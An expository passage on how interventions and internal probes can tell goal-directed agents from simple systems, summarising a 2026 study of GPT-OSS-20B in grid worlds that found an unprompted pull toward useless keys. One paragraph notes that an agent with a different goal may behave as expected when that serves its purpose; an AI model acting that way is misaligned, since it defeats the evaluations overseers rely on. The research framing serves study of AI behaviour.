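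The ball's score depends on which movements the analyst counts as options. If we treat its small movements as choices between left and right, a utility function that favors lower positions predicts them better than chance. If we count only the movements physics allows, the ball has one option at each moment and its score is $\log 1 = 0$.

### What intervention adds

The ball and the planner both move to one place and stay there, so a recording alone may not be enough to tell them apart. An experimenter can change the surroundings and observe how each responds. Xu and Rivera cite a proposal by Kenton and colleagues (2023) that a system is an agent when it would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

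Some interventions distinguish a planner from a ball in a bowl better than others. If we tilt the bowl, the ball rolls to the new lowest point, much as a planner goes to a new destination. If we put a wall in the way, the ball comes to rest against it, while the planner moves away from its destination for a while to get round. But an agent that only climbs the nearest slope would also get stuck, so the wall tests for planning, not for having a goal. An agent that wants to get round the wall but can't find the way would look like the ball too, so the experimenter must also test its ability to find a route.

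To test the guard, we could lock the door from B to C. A guard who only follows a fixed route stops at the door, but one who wants to check every room turns back and reaches C from the other side. To rule out the random walker, we can swap where two exits lead and tell the agent. A walker who picks exits at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the right exit in all ten trials, five before the swap and five after.

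Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran experiments of this sort with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model could see the whole of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square. The researchers reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal. An agent that had only learned to head for one corner would have done worse after some of these changes, but they found no significant difference in performance.

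They then added a useless key to some grids. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A recording of the model in the original grids could not have revealed this attraction, because those grids contained no keys. The attraction also complicates the claim that the model pursues only the goal in its prompt.

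Arghal and colleagues ended each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to filter out cases where the model got stuck going back and forth between squares. A model stuck this way fails at its task but would pass a loop test, like the models that alternated between two groups of paraphrases.

Interventions on behavior are also limited because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent with a different goal may still do what the experimenter expects when that serves its purpose. They therefore also trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. With these they recovered the model's next few planned moves and a rough map of the grid, including the model's position and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its mistakes may come from inaccuracies in the map rather than from pursuing something else.
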